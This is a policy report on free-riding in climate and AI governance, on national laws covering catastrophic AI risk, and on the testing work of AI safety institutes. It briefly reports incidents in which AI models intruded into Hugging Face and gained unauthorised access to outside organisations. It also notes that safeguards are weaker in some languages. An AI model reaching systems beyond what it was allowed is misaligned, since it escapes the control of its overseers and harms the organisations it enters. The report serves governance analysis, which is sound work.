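Laboratory experiments leave out domestic politics, including elections and the interests of groups such as coal miners and car owners. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) argue that climate policy depends mainly on conflict within countries between those who would lose from it and those who would gain. They say collective-action theory implies that governments match one another's efforts and do nothing without a treaty that limits free-riding, and that the record supports neither prediction. Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, two years before the UN adopted its climate convention. When the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, Europe and Japan went ahead with the protocol anyway.

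Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, reply that standard models of collective action imply neither prediction, so the evidence doesn't show whether free-riding matters. Nordhaus's formula supports their argument. It gives every country a carbon price above zero even without a treaty, and that price depends only on the country's share of the world economy and the damage per tonne, not on what other countries do. Free-riding is therefore compatible with both a small carbon tax in Finland and Europe's persistence after 2001.

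Both explanations can be true at once. A country's national interest might justify a carbon price of 50 cents, and resistance from its coal regions might then bring the price down to 10 cents. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023), in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, argue that evidence for free-riding is still missing. They have a point, because observed behaviour is weak evidence for a theory that would fit almost any behaviour.

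A government could be free-riding on AI risk even if it does not respond to what others do. A self-interested government cuts back when others do more only if their effort makes its own less useful, as Big Atlantis's spending did for Little Atlantis. If each contribution does the same good however much others contribute, a free-rider gives the same small amount throughout. A government that increases its effort when others do probably has another motive, or has learned something from them.

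Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, examined the climate laws of 199 countries and the European Union from 1990 to 2024 and found that countries passed more laws after years in which others had passed more. Policy strictness followed the same pattern. Melnick also reasoned that if governments were offsetting one another's effort, they should have done more after Donald Trump's victory in 2016 and less after Joe Biden's in 2020. There was no clear change after 2016, but after 2020 the chance that a country passed a climate law in a given month rose by about 7 percentage points, compared with an average of 12 percent.

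Melnick presents these as correlations rather than proof of cause. The 2020 estimate uses about four years of data on either side of the election, which also include the pandemic and the spending that followed, though the estimate holds after controlling for general trends. Melnick attributes the pattern to governments learning from each other. A country that invests in clean energy signals that it expects the investment to pay off, and that can outweigh other countries' temptation to free-ride.

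*Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges* compares pledges under the Paris Agreement and finds that other countries together promised cuts between 2.5 and 10.8 times as large as the American ones. This is weaker evidence against free-riding than the ratio suggests, because the United States emits roughly an eighth of the world's greenhouse gases, so proportional pledges would already give a ratio of about seven. Countries also do not always keep their pledges.

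Voters do not seem to insist that other countries act first. Tingley and Tomz (2014), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries. They found little support for cutting emissions only if others did, and much more for economic sanctions and public shaming, especially if the polluters had broken a treaty. In experiments in ten large emitters, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, found that a foreign government's pledge raised public support for ambitious policy only if it came without conditions. However, Fallucchi, Fares and Manzoni (2025), in *What Drives Inaction on Climate Change?*, conclude from a literature review that accurate beliefs about other people's efforts help to sustain cooperation.

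Free-riding seems to explain well why the world as a whole does too little about climate change, and why treaties without penalties add so little. It doesn't explain well why one country does more than another of similar size, or why a country changes its climate policy after an election. Domestic politics explains those differences better.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Every country emits greenhouse gases, but very few have a frontier lab. Malawi would help the climate slightly by cutting its emissions, but it would change nothing by banning the training of frontier models. A state without a frontier lab can still free-ride by leaving the cost of research, testing and diplomacy to others. A state with little to cut can still influence what other states agree to, as small island states did when governments adopted the 1.5°C goal.

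Barrett's reasoning does apply to treaties that share such costs. In the earlier example, a €20 million testing programme is worth €10 million to each of ten countries. If each pays €2 million and one leaves, the programme may shrink by a tenth. The country that leaves then saves €2 million and loses €1 million in benefits, so it gains by leaving. If the programme cannot run on €18 million, that country loses €10 million in benefits, so every country has a reason to stay. This minimum budget plays the same role as the known threshold in the experiments. It suggests that small states should pool money for projects with a fixed price, such as one laboratory or one computing cluster, rather than promise to spend more in general.

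Because so few countries build frontier models, a strong treaty among them looks more feasible than one on climate. Barrett's model allows a demanding treaty between two or three parties, such as the United States and China. But those two countries hold only about 21 percent of the world's population, so an agreement that served just their own citizens would be too lax for everyone else. They are also military rivals, and each fears that its own restraint would give the other an advantage. Countries in Barrett's model lose nothing when a neighbour does well, so the temptation to leave the treaty would be stronger for the United States and China than in his model.

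The threshold experiments apply best to AI, and they suggest a discouraging outlook. Nobody knows how capable a model would have to be before people lost control of it, or whether there is one such level. Climate scientists can express their uncertainty in degrees or parts per million, but AI has no agreed unit, since training compute is only a rough guide to capability. A vague warning of danger is like the experiments with a wide range of possible thresholds, where each player's extra effort seems to make almost no difference. Unlike many governments, the players were also certain that a threshold existed. However, the experiments' groups of six or ten are closer in size to the handful of frontier labs than to the 190 governments negotiating about emissions.

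A carbon price reaches nearly every household and threatens whole mining regions, so governments everywhere face organised opposition. A limit on frontier training would first affect a few companies, their investors and their chip suppliers, most of them in the United States, China and Taiwan. Other countries would lose some growth if better models arrived later, but few of their voters would lose their current jobs. If Aklin and Mildenberger are right about climate, governments without labs should find it politically easier to support limits on AI than to tax petrol. Neglect in those countries would then need an explanation other than domestic opposition, such as disbelief in the risk or fear of losing access to AI models.

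Their experience could still influence others, as in Melnick's account of climate policy. If one country shows that a law or a testing institute works at a tolerable cost, its neighbours can copy it. The parallel is imperfect because clean energy became cheap enough to be profitable, and safety testing is not yet profitable.

The largest difference between AI and climate is that a country can withhold access to AI but not a stable climate. Nordhaus lists the ability to exclude or penalise outsiders cheaply among the conditions for a successful club. Climate negotiators have to rely on trade penalties, whereas an AI club could reward its members with access to frontier models, which Washington restricted in June 2026. Open-weight models weaken this incentive, because an excluded country can download one that is some months behind the frontier.

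However, the countries with the labs hold the power to exclude. The United States could offer its models only to governments that meet a safety standard. Malawi cannot threaten the United States in the same way, and even the European Union would hurt its own businesses by closing its market to an American lab. Nordhaus's tariffs work in his model because they enrich the countries that impose them. By contrast, a government that bans a frontier model also harms its own country, so proposals for AI coalitions with penalties need something that members can withhold with little harm to themselves.

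## Do the laws of states without frontier labs address catastrophic AI risk?

Apart from the European Union, governments outside the United States, China and Taiwan have not limited frontier AI to address catastrophic risk, even though such limits would put few of their voters out of work. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to assess and test them for catastrophic risks. South Korea's law also binds developers, but it doesn't mention any catastrophic risk. The others have only guidance, an unfinished bill or nothing at all.

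### A map of twenty jurisdictions

The best evidence on this question comes from Schwab and colleagues, who read the legal texts of twenty jurisdictions as they stood on 30 July 2026. They looked for provisions on assessing the risks of general-purpose models, testing those models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Where a full search found nothing and an outside expert knew of nothing more, they recorded a confirmed absence, to distinguish jurisdictions with no rule from those nobody had checked.

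They found 382 provisions in 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas (fifteen without the EU law that applies directly in Germany). But only 85 provisions, or 22 percent, are binding. The EU and Brazil account for 44 of these, and ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026 and has no provisions of any kind.

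Even the 22 percent overstates how much binding law deals with catastrophe, because it includes rules on deepfakes and AI-generated sexual images. Twelve of Britain's 44 provisions are binding. All twelve are in the Online Safety Act and the Crime and Policing Act, and none puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. Brazil's eighteen binding provisions come from criminal law, election rules and a resolution on how courts may use AI.

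Few provisions deal directly with catastrophe. Among the provisions on risk assessment, 21 cover fundamental rights and 21 cover cyber risks, but only 11 cover help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 11 cover loss of control. Only five of the loss-of-control provisions apply before a model's release, and all five are in EU instruments. The survey also found 127 prohibitions. One concerns weapons of mass destruction, none concerns offensive cyber capability, and none takes effect at a set capability threshold. Nearly three-quarters of the prohibitions on loss of control come from the United Arab Emirates, and most of those are ethical advice, for example that an AI system should not hurt or deceive people autonomously.

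Testing is a more common subject, with 136 provisions, but 90 of them let the party responsible for the test check itself. Only six are binding. Schwab and colleagues state in their summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but in their detailed results they count Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as such a duty. No jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty on developers to report serious incidents.

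The survey lists several limits. Its twenty jurisdictions were chosen for variety, so the results may not hold for other countries. Its categories come partly from the AI Act, which helps the EU score well, and the number of provisions shows how much a government has written rather than how strict its rules are. AI models helped extract most of the provisions, though a researcher checked each one against the original text.

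These problems matter less for catastrophic risk than for the other topics, because any instrument that mentioned loss of control or weapons of mass destruction counted automatically. The exclusion of defence and national security law matters more, because a government might well put its rules on AI and biological weapons there, and might not publish them.

Government guidance can also have force without being law. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's AI guidance risks losing its licence, although the guidance isn't law.

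### What the EU requires and what it has enforced

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans nine practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. They include social scoring, scraping faces from the internet, and AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent. None of the nine concerns catastrophic risk. The Act also sets rules for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams. The part relevant to catastrophic risk is a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

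Developers of models with "systemic risk" have the heaviest duties, though a developer whose model passes the 10²⁵ threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. Article 55 requires these developers to test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body.

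A voluntary Code of Practice spells out these duties. Its safety chapter lists the risks to assess, including major accidents, loss of control, and help with weapons of mass destruction. Signatories test how much a model adds to what a person could do without it, and agree not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable. Schwab and colleagues point out that the Code binds only its signatories and that no official technical standard for these models exists yet. The law also doesn't require outside testers, so a developer can examine its own model.

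These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or punish anyone for the first year (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing and order a developer to reduce a risk. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €40 billion in sales could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion.

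The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, reports that developers with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. In September a Commission spokesman told providers to get their advanced models under control. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), he added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases.

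In October Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, disclosed that the EU's AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The office had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of reporting by Euronews, connects the questions to two incidents from the summer, in which OpenAI's models intruded into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

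Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*), probably because its duties apply to models a company places on the European market, and a model that breaks out of a test may not be on any market yet. If it does not cover them, the strongest law in any state without a frontier lab misses the stage at which loss of control might begin. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

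By early December the Commission appears to have imposed no fines under these rules and ordered no model off the market. Its new enforcement team started small, with 38 people according to McNeil (2026), *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*. The think tank Pour Demain recommended that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

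The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the Act's high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). These delays have drawn the most attention, but the rules for general-purpose models kept their original date, and the EU has begun to enforce them. Other countries have mostly copied the high-risk rules that the EU delayed. Schwab and colleagues found that none of them had adopted the EU's category of general-purpose models by name. It is disputed whether the EU's rules also change models sold elsewhere.

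### What other laws ask of a foreign developer

The table compares the EU with five other countries that have passed or drafted rules, as Schwab and colleagues found them in July 2026.

| Jurisdiction | What a foreign developer would have to do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Assess and test systemic-risk models, secure them and report serious incidents | Binding |
| South Korea | Assess and manage risks | Binding |
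| Japan | Pass checks before release and after major updates, if it sells to the government | Guidance, but a condition of sale |
| Brazil | Assess risks and report serious incidents | Bill since 2023 |
| Kenya | Assess risks, with auditors accredited by a regulator | Bill since February 2026 |
| Nigeria | Assess risks, with auditors accredited by a regulator | Bill since 2025 |

South Korea is the only country in the survey to have written binding duties for model developers on its own initiative. Its 2025 AI law and implementing decree single out a class of high-performance models. A model belongs to this class only if it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, is state of the art and poses a severe risk. In the EU, a tenth of that compute is enough for a model to be presumed to pose systemic risk.

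The Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ training operations would fall below Korea's threshold, though the EU's lower threshold probably still covers them. A threshold that looked strict when the government drafted it can miss frontier models a year later. The Korean law also has no channel for reporting serious incidents, although the government was consulting last summer on a notification rule for the largest models.

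Japan has no binding law aimed at general-purpose models. A company that wants to sell generative AI to the Japanese government has to complete check sheets and test the system before release and after each major update. The same conditions apply wherever the developer trained the model, but a developer that doesn't want a government contract can ignore them.

The drafts in Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria are more ambitious than anything in force in Japan, Canada or Britain. Kenya's bill would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers. But none of these drafts is binding, and Brazil's has been before its legislature for more than three years.

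### Neglect, weakness or other priorities?

Governments may have left these gaps because they aren't paying attention to catastrophic risk, because they can't control foreign companies, or because they reasonably care more about getting a share of AI's benefits. Each explanation fits some of the evidence.

States' lack of power over AI developers explains well why their laws focus on users of AI. About four in five of the 144 public bodies named in the survey's legal texts predate their work on AI, and most write rules for the people they already supervise. Financial regulators instruct banks, courts instruct judges and online-safety regulators instruct platforms. The EU is an expected exception, since it has the largest market in the sample and can regulate a developer in California. Schwab and colleagues suggest that the focus on users may be deliberate rather than a failed attempt to regulate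 models.

Two facts suggest that a lack of legal power over labs is not the whole explanation. Britain could put legal duties on Google DeepMind's London offices but has chosen voluntary cooperation. And eight jurisdictions, including Canada, Switzerland and Taiwan, require nobody to report a serious incident caused by a general-purpose model. A government can make its own hospitals and banks report such failures without any power over a foreign lab. India and Israel have done something similar by adding AI to reporting systems they already ran for cyberattacks and money laundering.

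The absence of such rules is the best evidence of neglect. Even a free-riding government should want them, because they would cost little and mainly protect its own people. Their absence suggests that these governments haven't thought much about AI incidents or don't expect them at home.

Ignorance is a less convincing explanation for governments that have built the means to study the risk. Thirty provisions give a national authority the job of testing AI, and Britain's documents name more kinds of risk than those of any other jurisdiction outside the EU. But there is no duty on developers. A Canadian expert told the researchers that Canada was unlikely to pass a general AI law because its priority was commercialisation. This suggests that the government knows about the risk but doesn't want to put off investors.

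The third explanation is hard to test here because the survey leaves out policies on computing power, skills and local languages. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that for many governments those policies are more pressing than the ones the survey covers. Okolo and Raji (2026) argue in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that Western governments and companies write the international rules, and that poorer countries are then invited to sign a text that reflects somebody else's concerns. By the "Global Majority" they mean countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have suffered economic marginalisation.

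Their main example is the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject. Five Latin American countries helped negotiate it, but no African country did, and by July 2025 no Global Majority country had signed. Schwab and colleagues add that the treaty mentions neither loss of control nor weapons of mass destruction, so governments that sign it take on no duty specific to either.

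The African Union's 2024 AI strategy shows what a different list of concerns looks like. As Okolo and Raji describe it, the strategy groups the risks into four kinds:

- environmental harm, such as electronic waste and data centres that strain water supplies
- failures of AI systems, such as bias and breaches of privacy
- structural effects, such as unemployment and unequal access to AI
- threats to African values, including misinformation and the loss of indigenous knowledge

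None of these is a global catastrophe, but they matter on a continent where only 37 percent of people use the internet. India's technology minister expressed a similar view in his foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, where he tied AI safety for poorer countries to inclusion and fair access to computing power.

The inequality from earlier in this report partly supports these priorities. A country of 20 million people that values a saved life at $200,000 would gain $4 million from a programme that lowered the probability of human extinction by one in a million. The richer country of 5.5 million would gain $55 million from the same programme. The gap reflects what each country can afford, not what its people's lives are worth, but a finance minister has to work within the budget. Spending on clinics or electricity would probably save more lives for the same money.

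This defence is much weaker for Canada, Switzerland or Japan, which can afford both. It also doesn't fit well with the drafts from Kenya and Nigeria, which would place heavier demands on developers than the laws of most rich countries do. Schwab and colleagues raise the possibility that governments are more willing to regulate when they have less of an AI industry to lose, but their sample is too small to settle it. Okolo and Raji show convincingly that poorer countries have had little say in the rules, but not that these countries would care less about catastrophic risk if they had more say. The Kenyan and Nigerian bills suggest that some might care a good deal.

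Chile's bill, which has been before the legislature since 2024, would bind foreign developers whose systems operate in Chile. Two Chilean experts told the researchers they expected it to go no further in its present form. Universities, companies and civil society groups opposed it at public hearings, and the government that took office in March 2026 has not backed it. The bill closely follows the EU's AI Act, so it covers ordinary uses of AI across the economy and gives far more people a reason to object than a narrow rule on frontier models would.

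## What have AI safety institutes outside the United States and China achieved?

A government without a frontier lab can still pay people to test other countries' models, even if it has passed no law about them. Britain does this on the largest scale. Its AI Security Institute has found flaws in models before their release, written testing software that other institutes use, and given ministers findings that they have repeated in public. Most of the other institutes have worked on testing methods. The EU's AI Office, unlike most of them, has a law to enforce. The British institute has none, so it can test unreleased models only when the labs agree to share them, and in September 2026 the White House asked two labs to withhold new ones.

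### Britain and the other institutes

Most of these institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), through which nine countries, including the United States, and the EU compare how they test models. The table lists the institutes of members other than the United States by age and shows what part each took in the Network's three joint tests.

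| Institute | Set up | Part in the joint tests |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Helped lead all three |
| EU's AI Office | Early 2024 | Took part in the second and third |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Helped lead the second and third |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Helped lead all three |
| Canada's AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Took part in the second and third |
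| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Took part in the second and third |
| France's INESIA | Early 2025 | Took part in the second and third |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2025 | Australia took part in the second and third before it had an institute |

Kenya, the Network's only African member, also joined the second and third tests. India announced its own institute in January 2025 but was not a Network member in mid-2026.

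Britain spends far more on its institute than Canada does, and probably more than any other country. Bloomberg calls the British institute the world's best-funded government AI body, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). In October 2026 the British government allocated it £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (EconoTimes, 2026). Canada's institute started with C$50 million over five years, or roughly £27 million. Even if the British money also had to last five years, it would be more than four times as much, from an economy less than twice the size of Canada's.

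One explanation, from Olson's theory, is that Canada can leave the testing to Britain, as Little Atlantis left its defence to Big Atlantis. But this compares only two countries, and Canada may instead care less about the risk.

Money also solves only part of the problem of expertise. The opinion piece *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with bringing top technical people into government for less than the private sector pays. This suggests that governments can recruit experts without matching the labs' salaries, although London has an unusually large pool of AI researchers to recruit from.

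Britain's institute has more experienced testers than the EU's small AI Office but less legal power. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute would need legislation to compel a company to share a model, which the AI Office can already do.

### What the Network's joint tests found

The Network began in November 2024 with a meeting in San Francisco. Just before it, the American, British and Singaporean institutes had all tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the teams used three public benchmarks and knew that at least two were probably too easy to distinguish between strong models. They mainly wanted to know whether three competent teams would get the same result.

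The three teams' results differed at first. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the Singaporean team measured an accuracy of 89.9 percent, against 94.8 for the British and 96.4 for the Americans. All three teams had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. They compared their code and the model's answers, and traced the difference to how their programs extracted the final answer and how long a response they allowed. If a program cuts the model off before it gives its answer, a solution that would have been correct counts as a mistake. With this corrected, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2.

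On the second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, the teams deliberately used different instructions. The benchmark asks questions about short passages, including some that the passage does not answer, to see whether the model makes something up. The British team scored the model at 73.3 out of 100, the Singaporeans at 77.5 and the Americans at 82.7. The Americans had spent more time refining their instructions and let the model reason before answering. If a law required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80 on a test of dangerous knowledge, a spread like this could mean that the same model needed safeguards according to one institute but not another.

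The third benchmark covered fourteen languages. The model did best in English and far worse in languages with little training text, such as Yoruba and Swahili. The American team, which ran this part, gave the model worked examples only in English. The members concluded that native speakers could help make such tests fairer.

According to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), the second joint test, in February 2025, followed up on language by checking whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. The teams gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. People and an AI model judged the answers and did not always agree. The safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others.

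This finding matters for catastrophic risk because a criminal who wants forbidden help can write in whatever language the safeguards cover worst and translate the answer. Safeguards are therefore a weakest-effort problem, like the sea wall, and a gap in Telugu endangers people who don't speak it. Labs in California have few Telugu speakers to look for such gaps, while India has tens of millions.

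The third test, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists three subjects: leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. It explains that a tester who looks only at an agent's final answer can miss how the agent got there. An agent might book the right flight but email the customer's passport details to a stranger in the process. Testers therefore have to examine each step, which takes much longer than marking a multiple-choice test. The purpose was again to improve testing methods, not to rank the models.

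### From "safety" to "measurement"

In December 2025 the Network's members met in San Diego, dropped "safety institutes" from its name and made Britain its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a return to long-term priorities and links the work to public trust and faster adoption of AI. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes the Network as an American creation and lists Washington's aims as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. Neither announcement mentions loss of control or weapons of mass destruction.

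In February 2026 the Network published a list of points its members agreed on, set out in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for example, that testers should decide what a test is for before running it and report their methods in enough detail for others to repeat them. Members had not settled how much to reveal about dangerous capabilities, or whether every test needs an explicit theory of how the thing it measures could cause harm.

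The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science released its first full guidance document, *Best Practice*, around the time of its summer meeting in Seoul. *Best Practice* covers automated tests, in which a computer marks the answers. It advises testers to avoid benchmarks on which every strong model gets nearly full marks, and to check a sample of the computer's marking against human judgement. It also has a section on getting a model's best performance, because a model may fail a badly worded test even if it has the ability being tested.

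The document leaves out the tests that matter most for catastrophe. It does not cover experiments on whether a model helps people do something they otherwise could not, which is the standard way to study help with biological weapons. It also omits tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, attempts to break its safeguards, and most tests of agents. The Network reasonably explains that new testers usually start with automated tests, and members plan to turn to agents next, but after almost two years the shared guidance covers only the easiest part of testing.

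Smaller institutes have also begun to publish their own advice, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. Singapore's institute explains how to test a complete product, not only the model inside it. Canada's argues for publishing as much as possible while withholding details that would help an attacker. The French institute recommends that testers with little money first ask who will use the result and what outcome would change that person's decision. This is good advice for any government considering founding an institute, because even a well-run test is wasted if nobody will act on it.

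### The dispute over British access

According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British institute, and Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham about it in the House of Commons. Politico reported on 24 September that Anthropic had withheld the model because the White House had asked it and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them.

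Politico reported, citing a senior administration official and one other person, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from British testers (Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). According to Stan, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US cybersecurity policy, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The administration official said the White House wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models. When Anthropic announced the model in question, Mythos 5.1, it said that only certain US organisations would have access. The British institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model.

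The request is therefore well established, even though the officials were anonymous, but its scope is less clear. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) mentions three models that the companies released on 22 September (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) and counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. Customers could already use these models when Politico published its report, so it was too late to find flaws before release, and a delay of a few weeks is enough to cause this.

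On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its mind. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, summarises the report, which credits behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The reversal reportedly covers unreleased models from Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters asked the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic for comment but got no immediate reply, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence for the request, because later accounts rely on the Telegraph's report.

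Butcher refers to a ban and an order, while the reports closest to the original sources refer to a request. The distinction may not have mattered much to the companies, since a company that depends on Washington's goodwill will usually do what it asks. In June the Commerce Department had cut off Anthropic's foreign users. In July, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, CNBC reported that the White House was deciding which organisations could join the labs' restricted-access programmes, although it called participation voluntary.

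Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The interruption was actually longer, because Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 by the time the request became public.

The labs had been cooperating until another government stopped them, so a British law might not have helped much, even though the usual criticism of voluntary access is that a lab can withdraw it whenever a test becomes inconvenient. If Parliament required labs to submit every model before selling it in Britain, a lab under pressure from Washington could keep the model off the British market, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. The EU probably has the same problem, because its law also applies to models on its market.

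In Washington's defence, it asked for access to the models first, not for indefinite exclusive access. A model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software is dangerous to share before anyone has repaired those weaknesses. Britain also got its access back within weeks of the news, which suggests that the Americans see some value in the institute's work or prefer not to offend an ally. A country with a smaller institute and less standing in Washington would have had less to bargain with.

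Two days after the Telegraph's report, Britain and Canada renewed their 2024 partnership on AI security. Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists cooperation on common standards, regular exchanges about new capabilities and risks, and the use of intelligence-sharing channels for sensitive reports. The two institutes will also "explore" exchanging staff and coordinating tests. The announcement contains no budget and no date for a first joint test. The partnership could still help if access becomes unreliable again, because institutes that pool their findings lose less when a lab shuts one of them out. But a request from Washington that named Canada too would remove that benefit.

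### What changed because of the institutes

Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the British institute found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, citing the annual report of its parent department. That is a real achievement, but the count doesn't show how serious the flaws were, whether the labs fixed them, or whether the labs would have found them anyway. Severity matters because one repair that blocks help with a biological weapon does far more good than five that stop rude answers. The best measure of a testing institute is how much its work reduces the number of dangerous flaws that reach the public, but nobody can observe how many would have reached the public without it.

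The institute does not need permission to test open-weight models, as it did with Kimi K3 in July. But because nobody can recall these models once they are released, its findings mainly help defenders prepare.

Other testers' use of the institute's software is easier to verify. The institute gives away Inspect, a program for running tests on AI models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes and independent testers use it, including some in the United States. The Network had already used Inspect and a second program, Moonshot, in its first joint test. Free software of this kind is a public good, and Washington cannot cut off access to it by asking a lab to withhold a model. Giving it away also fits poorly with the theory of free-riding, which predicts that Britain would not pay for something that mostly benefits foreigners. But Britain does gain influence over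 how others test, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that its companies could also gain a commercial advantage.

Ministers have used the institute's findings. In April 2026, ministers Kendall and Jarvis warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* (2026) that AI was taking over hacking work that once required rare skills. Around the same time, the institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos was substantially more capable at cyberattacks than any model it had tested before, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). Institute staff also have direct access to the prime minister's office. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, was an AI adviser to Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

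The strongest example is from November, when the institute's directors gave the prime minister advice of a kind that few heads of government receive from their own scientists. Their letter, published as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), is dated 29 November. The next day Burnham warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and called for an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that present safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

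It is hard to say how much of this the institute caused. The heads of Britain's three main intelligence agencies had also warned ministers about AI, according to Butcher, and the head of the National Cyber Security Centre published his own warning the same week as the April letter. Burnham might have made a similar speech without the institute, though probably a vaguer one. The institute has given less time to Members of Parliament. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that a July request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

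So far the advice has led to spending, defensive measures and diplomacy. The October plan that gave the institute £120 million also included £130 million for two cyber defence programmes and £100 million for a laboratory to study biological threats from AI. According to Butcher, Narayan was also preparing to tighten the rules that require critical infrastructure companies to report AI-related breaches. These measures reduce Britain's exposure, but none requires a frontier lab to change a model. OpenAI has promised the biology laboratory £100 million in computing power and model credits, and Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in similar help. The British government therefore relies on these companies for help as well as access, though it may one day have to regulate them.

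There is no public case in which an institute outside the United States and China stopped the release of a frontier model, and critics are right that these institutes have no power over whether such models are trained or released. Their testing is still useful, because a government cannot enforce a rule about dangerous capabilities until somebody can measure them in a way that holds up when a company disputes the result. The first joint test showed how easily two careful teams can disagree. The EU's Code of Practice already expects developers' tests to be valid and reproducible. If the institutes work out what that means in practice, the AI Office could use their methods to judge whether a lab has done enough, which would give Britain's testing expertise some of the legal force it lacks at home.

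## What have states without frontier labs promised at summits, and what followed?

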